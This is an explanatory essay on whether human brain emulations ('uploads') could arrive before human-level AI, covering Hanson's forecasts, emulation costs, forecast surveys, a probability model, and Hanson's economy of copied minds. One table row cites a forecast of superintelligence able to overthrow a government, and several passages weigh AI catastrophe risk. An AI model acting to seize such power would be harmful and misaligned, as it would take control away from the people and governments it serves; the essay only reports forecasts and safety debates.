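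The survey was small, and nobody had defined the distance the researchers were estimating. The extrapolation also assumes constant speed. If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance and that share doubles every five years, it will cover the rest in about 22 years rather than 380. The researchers reported steady progress, which was evidence against such acceleration at the time, but the effort going into AI has since grown enormously. Hanson thinks that research progress increases with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. By that rule, a hundredfold increase in effort would make progress ten times faster, so work that would have taken 300 years would take 30.

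Asking about one subfield at a time also treats translation, question answering and programming as separate projects, each needing a long time to reach human level. Language models improved at all three together through a single training process, so each subfield's history was a poor guide to its future.

Hanson may still have been right that progress comes in small steps. Developers improved language models mostly by training larger ones on more data and making many technical refinements. But small steps can add up quickly, so his evidence against sudden breakthroughs doesn't support his estimate of the total time.

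### Hanson's later statements

In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson treated the order of arrival as essential to his book. He wrote that even if ems took many centuries, they would still come before AI built by "the usual methods".

In another post, *Why age of em will happen*, published about three years after the book, Hanson seems even more confident. In the book he had given at least a 5% chance that its analysis would usefully describe the future, and he now raised this to 80%. The new figure requires only that uploads earn a substantial share of the world's income soon after they become as cheap as human workers, and he thought 10% might be enough. Uploads could earn that much even if other AI came first and already did many jobs. Hanson reasoned that human brains lose work to computers partly because they are stuck with biological hardware, and uploads would not be.

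When GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he was more cautious about which would come first. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he guessed that emulation was only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first, and gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI. He was still presenting the scenario in 2026, in his talk *The Age of EM* at a Foresight Institute event. By his own later account, the scenario could happen even if AI arrives first, so the talk does not show that he still expects emulation to come first.

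### Whether anyone could port a brain

Hanson added the condition to his analogy that someone who ports a program has to understand the language it was written in. Programming languages have manuals that define every instruction, and an engineer can test each translation, but no such manual exists for neurons.

According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, each entry in such a manual would have to record that a neuron of a certain type, in a certain state, received certain inputs and was in a new state some time later. To produce one entry, researchers would grow a neuron in a dish for one to three months, stimulate it, preserve it at a chosen moment and measure its molecules. Measurement kills the neuron, so each one provides only one endpoint. At large scale, each measurement might cost $30 to $100.

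Nobody knows how many entries the manual would need, so its price is very uncertain:

| Measurements | Approximate cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5 to $1 billion |
| 100 million | $5 to $10 billion |
| 10 billion | $0.5 to $1 trillion |

The manual's cost would range from far less than that of scanning a human brain, at the top of the table, to more than anyone could afford, at the bottom. Simulating the molecules would give a full history of each change instead of only its endpoint, but with present methods each simulation would cost between $20,000 and $2 million. These are rough figures from appendices that the post's author says the AI model Claude mostly wrote.

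If people differ mainly in their wiring, and everyone's neurons follow much the same rules, researchers might only have to work out those rules once. Each new upload would then need only a scan. But some rules would probably have to differ between people, because the post points out that a small variation in a single gene, COMT, measurably affects how people think.

The fly model by Shiu and colleagues supports premise 3, because a very short manual was enough to predict some simple behaviour. But the model cannot learn, and the rules for learning are the least known.

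Premise 4 has held up better, because researchers have gone from mapping the roundworm's nervous system to mapping whole fly brains since Hanson wrote his essay. But the premise also requires recording each unit's internal state, which most of these scans do not do, and researchers still cannot map a whole human brain.

Porting also differs economically from other ways of making software. A port with a few mistranslated instructions may be useless, and Hanson himself called ems an "all-or-nothing" technology in *Why age of em will happen*. An upload that is 80% complete cannot do 80% of a person's job. Imperfect AI, by contrast, can still translate documents or write code, so developers can sell each version to help pay for the next. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, brain emulation probably receives tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI attracts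 hundreds of billions. Hanson expected heavy investment in uploading once it worked, but that money would come too late to fund the decades of research needed first.

### Brain-inspired AI

If neuroscientists do start to work out how neurons compute and learn, AI developers could use the same discoveries, and they would not need all of them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that research aimed at emulation might therefore first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying anyone's brain.

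Uploads have to wait for the slowest of their ingredients, but human-level AI arrives as soon as any one route to it succeeds:

$$T_{\text{AI}}=\min(T_{\text{hand-designed}},\,T_{\text{trained}},\,T_{\text{brain-inspired}})$$

Progress on $T_{\text{models}}$ can also bring $T_{\text{brain-inspired}}$ forward, so uploading research partly helps its own competitor.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, goes further in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He starts from the idea that brains probably do some useful things in ways that are impossible to understand in practice, though he does not argue that they are impossible to understand in principle. One of his examples is a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but engineers struggled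 to explain how. Some of its components had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse without them.

Byrnes thinks that AI developers can avoid most of this complexity. He argues that large parts of the brain, including the cortex, start with very little knowledge and learn during a person's life. A developer would need to reproduce the learning procedure and something like the drives that steer it, but not everything an adult has learned. Similarly, the code that trains a language model is much shorter than the list of billions of numbers that training produces.

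On the podcast Brain Inspired, Byrnes argued that the timeline for brain-like AI depends on how long it would take to understand the brain well enough to build AI. He said that people who think it must be centuries away because the brain is so complicated are instead estimating how long it would take to understand the brain completely. The Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025) covers his reasons for thinking that brain-like AI might be the most plausible route to human-level AI.

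Hanson doubts there is a compact procedure to borrow. He told AI Impacts that intelligence comes from having many tools, none of them fully general. He reads the research as showing that humans pulled ahead of other primates through several modest improvements to the brain rather than a new architecture. He also thinks engineers could not yet reproduce all the small, messy abilities of an insect, even with enough computing power.

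In *Researcher returns diminish* he compared studying a brain's circuits to reading another programmer's "spaghetti code", which is so tangled that a reader learns little from it. He doubted that inspecting the circuits would come anywhere near doubling the pace of AI research. He was discussing a world that already had uploads to inspect, so the objection should be even stronger if only partial scans existed.

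Hanson and Byrnes agree that brains are messy, but the consequences depend on where the mess is. If it lies in how billions of fairly simple units connect, a scan would copy it without anyone having to understand it, and porting would have an advantage. If much of it lies inside the units, or in effects that bypass the wiring, someone would have to understand it before building an upload. Thompson's chip is an example of the second case, because a perfect wiring diagram would have left out something the circuit needed to work. The roundworm's signalling outside its synapses suggests that brains are at least partly like this too. Brain-inspired AI would face the same problem only if the messy parts were essential to intelligence.

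So far, neuroscience has given AI developers few shortcuts. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sorts the main advances in deep learning by how much brain research influenced them. It finds a strong influence on only two, the original idea of an artificial neural network and the convolutional networks used for images, both from before 1990. It finds no influence on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or on the standard algorithm for training networks. Deep learning has overtaken uploading without being designed by hand or closely modelled on the brain.

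### Training at scale

In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin writes that when digital minds and detailed brain measurement both seemed remote, a sensible futurist would have bet against seeing either, but that 25 years later digital intelligence had come from machine learning rather than brain measurement.

Premise 1 still holds in a narrow sense, because no engineer has written out the rules by which a language model answers a question. But Hanson considered only two ways of getting an intelligent program, writing one and porting one. Training is a third way. Like porting, it doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it also avoids the need for a brain scan.

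This also changed the meaning of premise 2. Hanson expected powerful computers to arrive before anyone knew how to make them intelligent, which would give uploads a chance to come first. An example in his 1994 essay assumed that running a brain would take $10^{15}$ instructions a second. About 15 H100 chips can do that much arithmetic, though the detailed estimates for an emulation are hundreds to thousands of times higher. So hardware that met his assumption did arrive first, as he predicted. But the cheap hardware that was supposed to favour uploads also provided what AI most needed, because training takes enormous amounts of computing power.

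In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson defined the usual methods as "hand-coded algorithms including statistics". Training a neural network is a statistical method, so his later forecasts cannot be excused as being only about hand-written programs.

In *Why age of em will happen*, Hanson gave another reason to think these methods would struggle. He argued that evolution produced tightly integrated brains, while programmers build software from separate modules. Modular software is quicker to write but becomes outdated sooner, and he thought that for a long time, matching brains at what they do best would take unrealistically large investments. This describes conventional software well, but a trained network is not a set of neat modules, and the investments have turned out to be very large.

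Hanson usually responds to impressive AI by pointing out that every decade since the 1950s has had exciting demonstrations. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he proposed tracking how much the world pays for AI compared with human labour, a share that was then tiny and rising slowly. This test is reasonable because it measures usefulness rather than excitement, but it addresses how near AI is, whereas Hanson's claim is about which technology comes first. Language models already do a lot of paid mental work, and emulations do not yet do any.

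### Whether to fund emulation

If uploads would be safer than AI, it might make sense to help uploading catch up. Hanson already wanted to speed up uploading in 1994, though for a different reason. Computers get cheaper every year, so the later uploading arrives, the faster and more numerous the first uploads could be. He expected a late transition to be more sudden, to carry a greater risk of war and unrest, and to give a few early uploads a larger advantage over everyone else.

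Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, who worked at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that emulation might offer a way to build safe AI. An upload of a trusted researcher would start with human motives, which nobody knows how to program reliably. Colleagues could test it, save copies and restore an earlier one if something went wrong. Many fast copies could also do years of AI safety work in much less time.

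Bostrom took these advantages seriously but gave two reasons for caution. Emulation research might lead to neuromorphic AI, which could be the most dangerous outcome because it might lack human motives and have a design its makers don't understand. And if uploads came first, humanity would still have to survive the later arrival of superhuman AI, so it would face two dangerous transitions instead of one.

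The first of these can be written as a simple condition. Suppose that funding emulation raises the chance that uploads come first by $a$ and the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first by $b$, both at the expense of other AI. If $R$ is the risk of catastrophe in each case, funding reduces the total risk only if

$$a\,(R_{\text{other AI}}-R_{\text{uploads}})>b\,(R_{\text{neuromorphic}}-R_{\text{other AI}}).$$

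The second transition increases $R_{\text{uploads}}$, unless uploads use their head start to make later AI safer. Bostrom concluded that promoting emulation makes the most sense for someone who is very pessimistic about controlling AI, is not too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and thinks that uploads and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. The last condition now looks the hardest to meet.

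*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that $b$ is likely to be much larger than $a$. A finished human upload would be very valuable, but a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would mainly give AI developers new ideas. Most projects that made any progress would end up in that range.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay mostly agreed but made an exception for mapping the wiring of whole brains. Byrnes has made a similar argument elsewhere. He hopes that maps of the regions behind human drives and social instincts will show how to give AI kinder motives, and he thinks research into how the cortex learns would mostly make AI more capable. If he is right, the effect of emulation funding depends heavily on which part of the work it pays for.

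*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* tries to measure how much this spending would speed up AI. It assumes that neuroscience is responsible for about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends in a year on the relevant kind of neuroscience. The estimated effect is then

$$0.03\times0.07\times365\ \text{days}\approx0.8\ \text{days}.$$

The low estimate is 0.2 days and the high estimate is about four days. The high estimate allows for a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience produces a breakthrough worth five years of AI progress.

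This calculation assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as an average dollar of relevant neuroscience. The critics worry that emulation research would help much more than average, because it aims to find out exactly how neurons compute and learn. If it were ten times as helpful, $100 million would bring AI forward by about eight days. That is still very little, so the objection is stronger against a programme costing many billions, for which this simple multiplication no longer works.

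The same post finds that the benefits are small too. It expects AI to come first and to do most of the remaining work on uploading, so $100 million spent beforehand would bring uploads forward by only about 0.3 months, or nine days. A gain that small could matter if governments had halted AI development and the halt was about to collapse. Let $h$ be the chance of collapse each month, $T$ the number of months needed to build uploads, and $\Delta$ the number of months saved. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is roughly

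$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}.$$

This is largest when $h=1/T$, which gives about 0.9% for $T=12$ and $\Delta=0.3$. The post uses 0.3% as more realistic. It puts the chance that AI development stops and uploads are also useful for safety at 1%.

Some supporters of uploading have much larger efforts in mind. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work* records a discussion of one such plan with Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Early on, they discussed whether barcoding neurons would hold the plan back. A moonshot could save far more than nine days, but it would still have to beat an AI industry with thousands of times more money than emulation research has now. Without a long halt to AI development, safer uploads would probably arrive too late to do the job Shulman and Salamon intended.

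## Forecasts for emulation and for human-level AI compared

Published forecasts for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to about 2125. Recent forecasts for AI that matches human experts mostly fall between 2027 and 2050. The emulation forecasts are hard to compare with one another because some refer to a copy of a particular brain and others to a generic human brain.

### Sandberg's 100,000 futures

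Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated a 50% chance of a human emulation by 2064, if one ever arrives. The 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg co-wrote, estimated when computers would be powerful enough to emulate a brain as a spiking network (2019) or at the level of electrophysiology (2033), if they kept improving at the usual rate. Some writers mistakenly credit the 2064 date to the roadmap.

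Sandberg's Monte Carlo model generated 100,000 random futures and counted the outcomes. For each future, it chose the level of detail required, a path for the price of computing, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a starting date within 30 years for serious scanning research. A working scan followed about a decade after that date on average, while the time needed for the neuroscience was much less predictable. Emulation arrived once the computing, the scan and the neuroscience were all ready. The model requires a scan of one human brain, so its dates are for a copy of a particular brain.

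In the futures where emulation succeeded, it arrived between 2053 and 2080 half of the time and before 2040 only 2.4% of the time. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of these successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of all futures, computers stopped improving before they were powerful enough, and emulation never arrived.

Hanson objected to that last result in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*. He could accept that prices would fall more slowly, but found it implausible that they would soon stop falling forever. A later version of the paper includes a test without the floor. The hardware then eventually arrives in every future, but the curve follows a slower long-term trend, and this change of curve alone shifts the median by half a century, to 2115.

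Sandberg describes the inputs as "the author's own guesses". The chips for a modestly detailed emulation already exist, so the hardware guesses now matter less than the neuroscience guess, which nobody has found a better way to make.

### Surveys of neuroscientists and biostasis practitioners

Neuroscientists expect a longer wait. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024, including 33 who study how brains store memories. It defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour would be indistinguishable from that of the biological brain it copies, so these dates are also for emulating a particular individual. The table gives the median answers.

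| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are coarse because respondents picked from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 to 2150. An answer of 2125 could therefore mean anything from about 2110 to 2137.

Their views on memory help explain the caution. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. But only 46% agreed that someone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static map of a brain and its molecules. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents may hold a view near the median.

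Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether a preserved brain could in theory become an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40% if researchers knew only how that species' neurons generally behave, and 62% if they had also recorded the same animal's brain cells. A 50% chance of a human emulation by 2125 fits the 62% estimate better than the 40% one. That may be a problem for the forecast, because the higher estimate assumes recordings from the same brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of individual cells to cover only a limited part of large brains for the foreseeable future. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* had already named tiny probes for collecting neural data as one of its two greatest uncertainties.

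Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists responded. However, the invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't attract many emulation enthusiasts. Respondents also answered before the 2025 advances in tracing software and expansion microscopy.

Biostasis practitioners, who preserve people in the hope of reviving them later, are more optimistic. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 of them. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, and 14 of the 22 expected it to be the first revival method available. The forecast has no date, and respondents had to assume that technology would keep advancing and that the preserved brains would remain in storage. McKenzie and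 colleagues acknowledge that people who choose this work are likely to be optimistic about it.

### Schons's dates and costs

Schons expects much faster progress, based on technological trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers.

| Target | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 3 to 8 years | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s, perhaps 10 years later | About $1 billion, perhaps 10 times more |
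| Human | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later | Tens of billions of dollars, perhaps 10 times more |

The mouse and human dates depend on first emulating a smaller brain. Schons calls the dates optimistic, and the cost estimate for a human emulation looks low even by his own figures, because he puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion. The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the small animals and "a few decades" for a human, but its article reports on the survey that Schons led, so it isn't independent support.

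The human emulation Schons forecasts is also less than an upload. He expects researchers to combine data from many individuals, so the first one would be a generic brain without any one person's memories. That probably explains part of the gap between his dates and those in the surveys, but it can't explain all of it, because the neuroscientists put even a worm emulation at 2045, more than a decade after Schons expects one of a fly or fish.

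### AI in December 2026

AI is now proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems with a million-dollar reward. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Claude has since cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, writes that researchers are fascinated and uneasy, and that AI's abilities are still accelerating.

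AI is also speeding up its own development. Patel cites METR, an evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI in its research. By Anthropic's count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

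Current AI is not yet human-level, meaning able to do nearly all mental work as well as people can. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees little evidence that current systems can ask powerful new questions or open new fields of mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also says that the models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work.

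### What the AI forecasts mean

Forecasters use different milestones, so their dates need to be read alongside their definitions.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
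| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | "Full automation" | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it comes this century |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it comes this century |

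Christiano's forecast comes from Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts come from Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), whose introduction does not define "full automation". The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

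Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can improve itself enormously without more chips or new data. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then accelerate. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to give it more than a 10 to 20% chance in the next three years.

The definition of human-level AI can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

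The later dates deserve less weight because their forecasters have a record of underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute also polled its panel before the autumn's mathematical results.

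Forecasts of short timelines can be unstable too. Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. During 2025, Kokotajlo moved his predicted dates later, and in 2026 he moved them earlier again, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*.

### The chance that uploads come first

A simple model turns these dates into a probability. Suppose the wait for each technology follows a lognormal distribution, in which taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. Let $m_E$ and $m_A$ be the median waits from 2026 for emulation and AI, $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_A$ the spreads of their logarithms, and $\rho$ the correlation between those logarithms. The chance that emulation comes first is

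$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln m_A-\ln m_E}{\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2-2\rho\,\sigma_E\sigma_A}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

A reasonable median for emulation is 60 years. Sandberg's 2064 is 38 years away and the neuroscientists' 2125 is 99 years away. The geometric mean of those waits is about 61 years. A spread of 0.6 gives an 80% chance of a wait between 28 and 129 years, which is slightly wider than either source implies. For AI, Erdil's median of 14 years and a spread of 0.8, which reflects greater disagreement, give an 80% chance of a wait between 5 and 39 years.

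If the two waits are independent, the denominator is $\sqrt{0.36+0.64}=1$. For Erdil's date the calculation is then

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\ln\tfrac{14}{60}\right)=\Phi(-1.46)\approx7\%.$$

The table repeats it for other medians.

| Emulation median | AI in 2050 | AI in 2040 | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 (Schons, generic brain) | 53% | 33% | 4% |
| 2064 (Sandberg) | 32% | 16% | 1% |
| 2086 (60 years) | 18% | 7% | 0.3% |
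| 2125 (neuroscientists) | 8% | 3% | 0.07% |

Emulation is more likely than AI to arrive first only in the top left corner, which combines Schons's optimistic date for a generic brain with one of the latest forecasts for AI. An upload of a particular person would take longer. The AI milestones are also stricter than human-level AI, so human-level AI would probably arrive before these dates.

Two features of the forecasts have the opposite effect. The panel's 2050 date is conditional on AI arriving this century, which its superforecasters gave an 80% chance and its experts a similar one. Widening the curve to match both the date and the 80% raises the 18% to about 29%, but allowing a one-in-five chance that emulation never works lowers that to 23%. Erdil's forecast gives early dates more probability than a lognormal curve allows. Treating his 20% chance before 2029 separately, while keeping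 the 2040 median, raises the 7% to 9%.

Correlation between the two arrival times matters more. Better computers, a richer economy and AI research tools would bring both technologies forward, so if emulation comes early, AI probably will too, which makes emulation less likely to arrive first. With a correlation of 0.5, the three chances in the 60-year row fall from 18%, 7% and 0.3% to 10%, 2% and 0.01%.

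The correlation could be negative if governments halted AI development and its money and researchers moved into neuroscience. With a correlation of −0.5, emulation's chances rise to 23%, 12% and 1.3%. A long halt would also push back the median for AI, which would have a larger effect.

### Why AI's help cannot reverse the order

Human-level AI could make emulation arrive much sooner by tracing neurons, designing experiments and finding better models of synapses. But it can only do so once it exists, and by then it has already come first. Let $T_0$ be the date at which emulation would arrive without help from human-level AI, $T_A$ the date at which that AI arrives, and $L$ the time that emulation would still need with its help. Emulation arrives at

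$$T_E=\min(T_0,\;T_A+L).$$

Since $L$ is greater than zero, $T_E$ is earlier than $T_A$ only when $T_0$ is also earlier than $T_A$. If forecasters have already allowed for help from human-level AI, their dates are too early to use as estimates of $T_0$, and the table overstates the chance that uploads come first.

Weaker AI can help before then, as it already does with proofreading, but it also helps AI developers. Doubling the speed of both fields would halve both median waits, leaving their ratio, and therefore the probability that emulation comes first, unchanged. For emulation to have an even chance of coming first, AI tools would have to speed it up 4.3 times as much as they speed up AI research if the median for human-level AI is 2040, and 15 times as much if it is 2030.

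Schons gives good reasons to expect the opposite. Emulation has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. Much of the skill comes from years of laboratory practice. If a fifth of a project's time is physical work that AI cannot shorten, AI can make the whole project at most five times faster, however quickly it does the rest.

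The same limits would slow emulation after human-level AI arrives. A 2026 estimate puts the remaining wait at about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. More realistically, it would take a year or longer. The main steps have to happen largely in sequence:

1. Researchers work out how neurons respond and change. Each batch of cultured neurons has to mature before the experiments on it can begin.
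2. They scan at least one mouse brain and test the resulting emulation. Even an optimistic round of building and testing might take two months, and several rounds may be necessary.
3. They scan a human brain. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however many machines are available, and extra microscopes can shorten only the imaging.

Researchers have to emulate a mouse brain before a human one, because a team that missed an important molecule when scanning a human brain could not scan that brain again. Testing whether an emulation learns normally over a simulated year would also take more than two months, even at five times normal speed.

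If Patel is right about AI, an upload could exist in the 2030s, about 90 years before the neuroscientists' median estimate. It would still come after human-level AI, and only if whoever controlled that AI chose to build one.

### What large funding could change

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5,000 people work on emulation or in neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, and that under a tenth of them work on emulation directly. Modest sums can make a visible difference in a field this small. Schons says that the combined recording and wiring data for one zebrafish have cost more than $10 million since 2019, and that later datasets should be much cheaper. His $100 million for a fly or fish would pay for a production line that records and scans many animals. Zanichelli and colleagues want specialised organisations with reliable long-term funding to do this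 work, because it involves more engineering than most academic labs can manage.

Money has less effect on whether uploads arrive before human-level AI. If a large programme recruited everyone in the neighbouring fields, the workforce would grow tenfold. By Hanson's rule that progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, emulation would advance about 3.2 times faster, and the median wait would fall from 60 years to 19. Uploads would then have about a 59% chance of arriving first if the median forecast for human-level AI is 2050, 38% if it is 2040 and 6% if it is 2030.

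That estimate is generous because it assumes that the new researchers are productive immediately, although many of the skills take years to learn, and that AI developers gain nothing from the programme's discoveries. It also applies the rule to experiments whose pace depends on living tissue.

Large funding could therefore put emulation first only if human-level AI takes until about 2040 or later. If Patel's date is right, human-level AI could arrive before even the fly or fish emulation that Schons expects in three to eight years. On Erdil's forecast, a human emulation would have to arrive by about 2040 to have an even chance of coming before human-level AI. The US National Institutes of Health, which runs one of the largest brain-mapping programmes, hopes to have the infrastructure by 2033 to map the complete wiring of a mouse brain.

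## The economy of copied minds that Hanson expects

Most of Hanson's 1994 essay is about what happens once uploads join the workforce. Hanson assumes that uploads will arrive while employers still need human labour. If they do, he expects wages to fall towards the cost of running an upload and the world as a whole to become much richer.

### From one lawyer to 44 million

A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train, but a copy of an upload has the original's skills as soon as it starts running. If someone pays for it, the number of uploads can therefore grow as fast as factories can build computers to run them.

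Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and belongings, so the copy would have to start without them. Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy could even start with a loan for its own computer and pay it off.

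Hanson gives no figures for this example, so the following ones are invented. A million lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. With $N$ million lawyers, the wage is

$$w=\frac{\$100{,}000}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Each copy pays $8,000 a year for power and upkeep and $4,000 towards its loan. The upload thinks a copy needs another $3,000 to have a life worth living, so she agrees to new copies until the wage falls to $15,000.

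| Lawyers | Wage | Left after running costs and loan | Does she agree to another copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $88,000 | Yes |
| 4 million | $50,000 | $38,000 | Yes |
| 16 million | $25,000 | $13,000 | Yes |
| 44 million | $15,000 | $3,000 | Copying stops here |
| 64 million | $12,500 | $500 | No |

A human lawyer who needs $30,000 a year to live would have to leave the profession much earlier, once there were about 11 million lawyers. Hanson's argument holds even if most uploads refuse to be copied. It requires only a few who agree, provided there are enough of them that they can't conspire to keep wages up.

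By the end, each lawyer earns 85% less, but lawyers' total pay has risen from $100 billion to about $670 billion. The total rises only if clients buy much more legal work as it gets cheaper. If they didn't, lawyers as a group would earn less, and the gains would go to clients and to the owners of other kinds of capital.

Uploads could also enter trades that none of them knew. An investor would lend one upload the money to train, then recover the cost from the many copies made of it afterwards. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies.

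### Which minds would spread

Now suppose that another uploaded lawyer needs only $1,000 a year after costs. She accepts new copies until the wage falls to $13,000, when there are about 59 million lawyers. The first upload stopped at 44 million, so all the later copies come from the second. The average lawyer now accepts a harder life, although no individual has changed her mind about what makes life worth living. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people who will work for little, since they are the most likely to repay.

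Attitudes to death would change in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a copy costs $10,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $200,000. Making such copies is profitable on average, but nine out of ten run out of money and lose the computers they run on. Some uploads would regard that as death and refuse. Others would see it as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because an earlier copy survives and only recent memories are lost. Hanson expects the second group to take more of these gambles and become more common.

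Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a family of copies the best long-term return, including any leisure that makes them more productive, so he doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Uploads who copied themselves simply because they liked the idea would eventually run out of money. Raising children would rarely pay, because copying a trained adult would be much cheaper.

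Hanson also expects most workers to be copies of a few originals. Early uploads would already have experience, a reputation, and training costs spread over many copies. He thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

### Hanson's advice

People who live on their wages have the most to lose, so Hanson advises them to own assets such as mutual funds and property. Someone with shares in companies that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. He also suggests selling part of one's future wages in exchange for shares, which would have to happen early because buyers won't pay much for wages they expect to collapse. Selling future wages also does little for people whose wages are already low, and Hanson concedes that many who could diversify won't.

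Hanson advises governments to tax uploads and copying rather than ban them. A ban would probably move uploading to another country, while a tax would preserve much of the growth and fund compensation for the losers. He acknowledges that such a tax would, awkwardly, take money from poor individual uploads and give it to richer humans.

Hanson also wants uploads to live, work and trade with everyone else under the same institutions. He argues that violence is more common between separated groups, and that treating uploads as property or banishing them to space would risk a revolt.

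A delay would make the change more sudden and unequal only if it held back scanning or neuroscience while computers kept getting cheaper. The faster computing costs fell, the larger the effect would be. If they halved every two years, a ten-year delay would let the first upload's backers run 32 times as many copies for the same money and fill more jobs before anyone else was ready.

### What The Age of Em adds

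In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people's uploads are competing for jobs. Most wages would go to 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Pay would no longer depend much on talent, because the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as the worst. Hanson therefore predicts that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, in a passage quoted on Econlib by his colleague Bryan Caplan, an economist.

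"Spurs" would do most of the work. An upload would make these copies of itself at the start of a workday, and they would end or retire when the day was over. Employers wouldn't have to pay for a spur's sleep or leisure, which would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

Uploads could retire by slowing down. In a review on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines an upload with $10 in savings in a world where running at normal speed costs $100 a year. At 1% interest, the savings earn 10 cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely. The retiree would experience one week for about every 19 years that pass.

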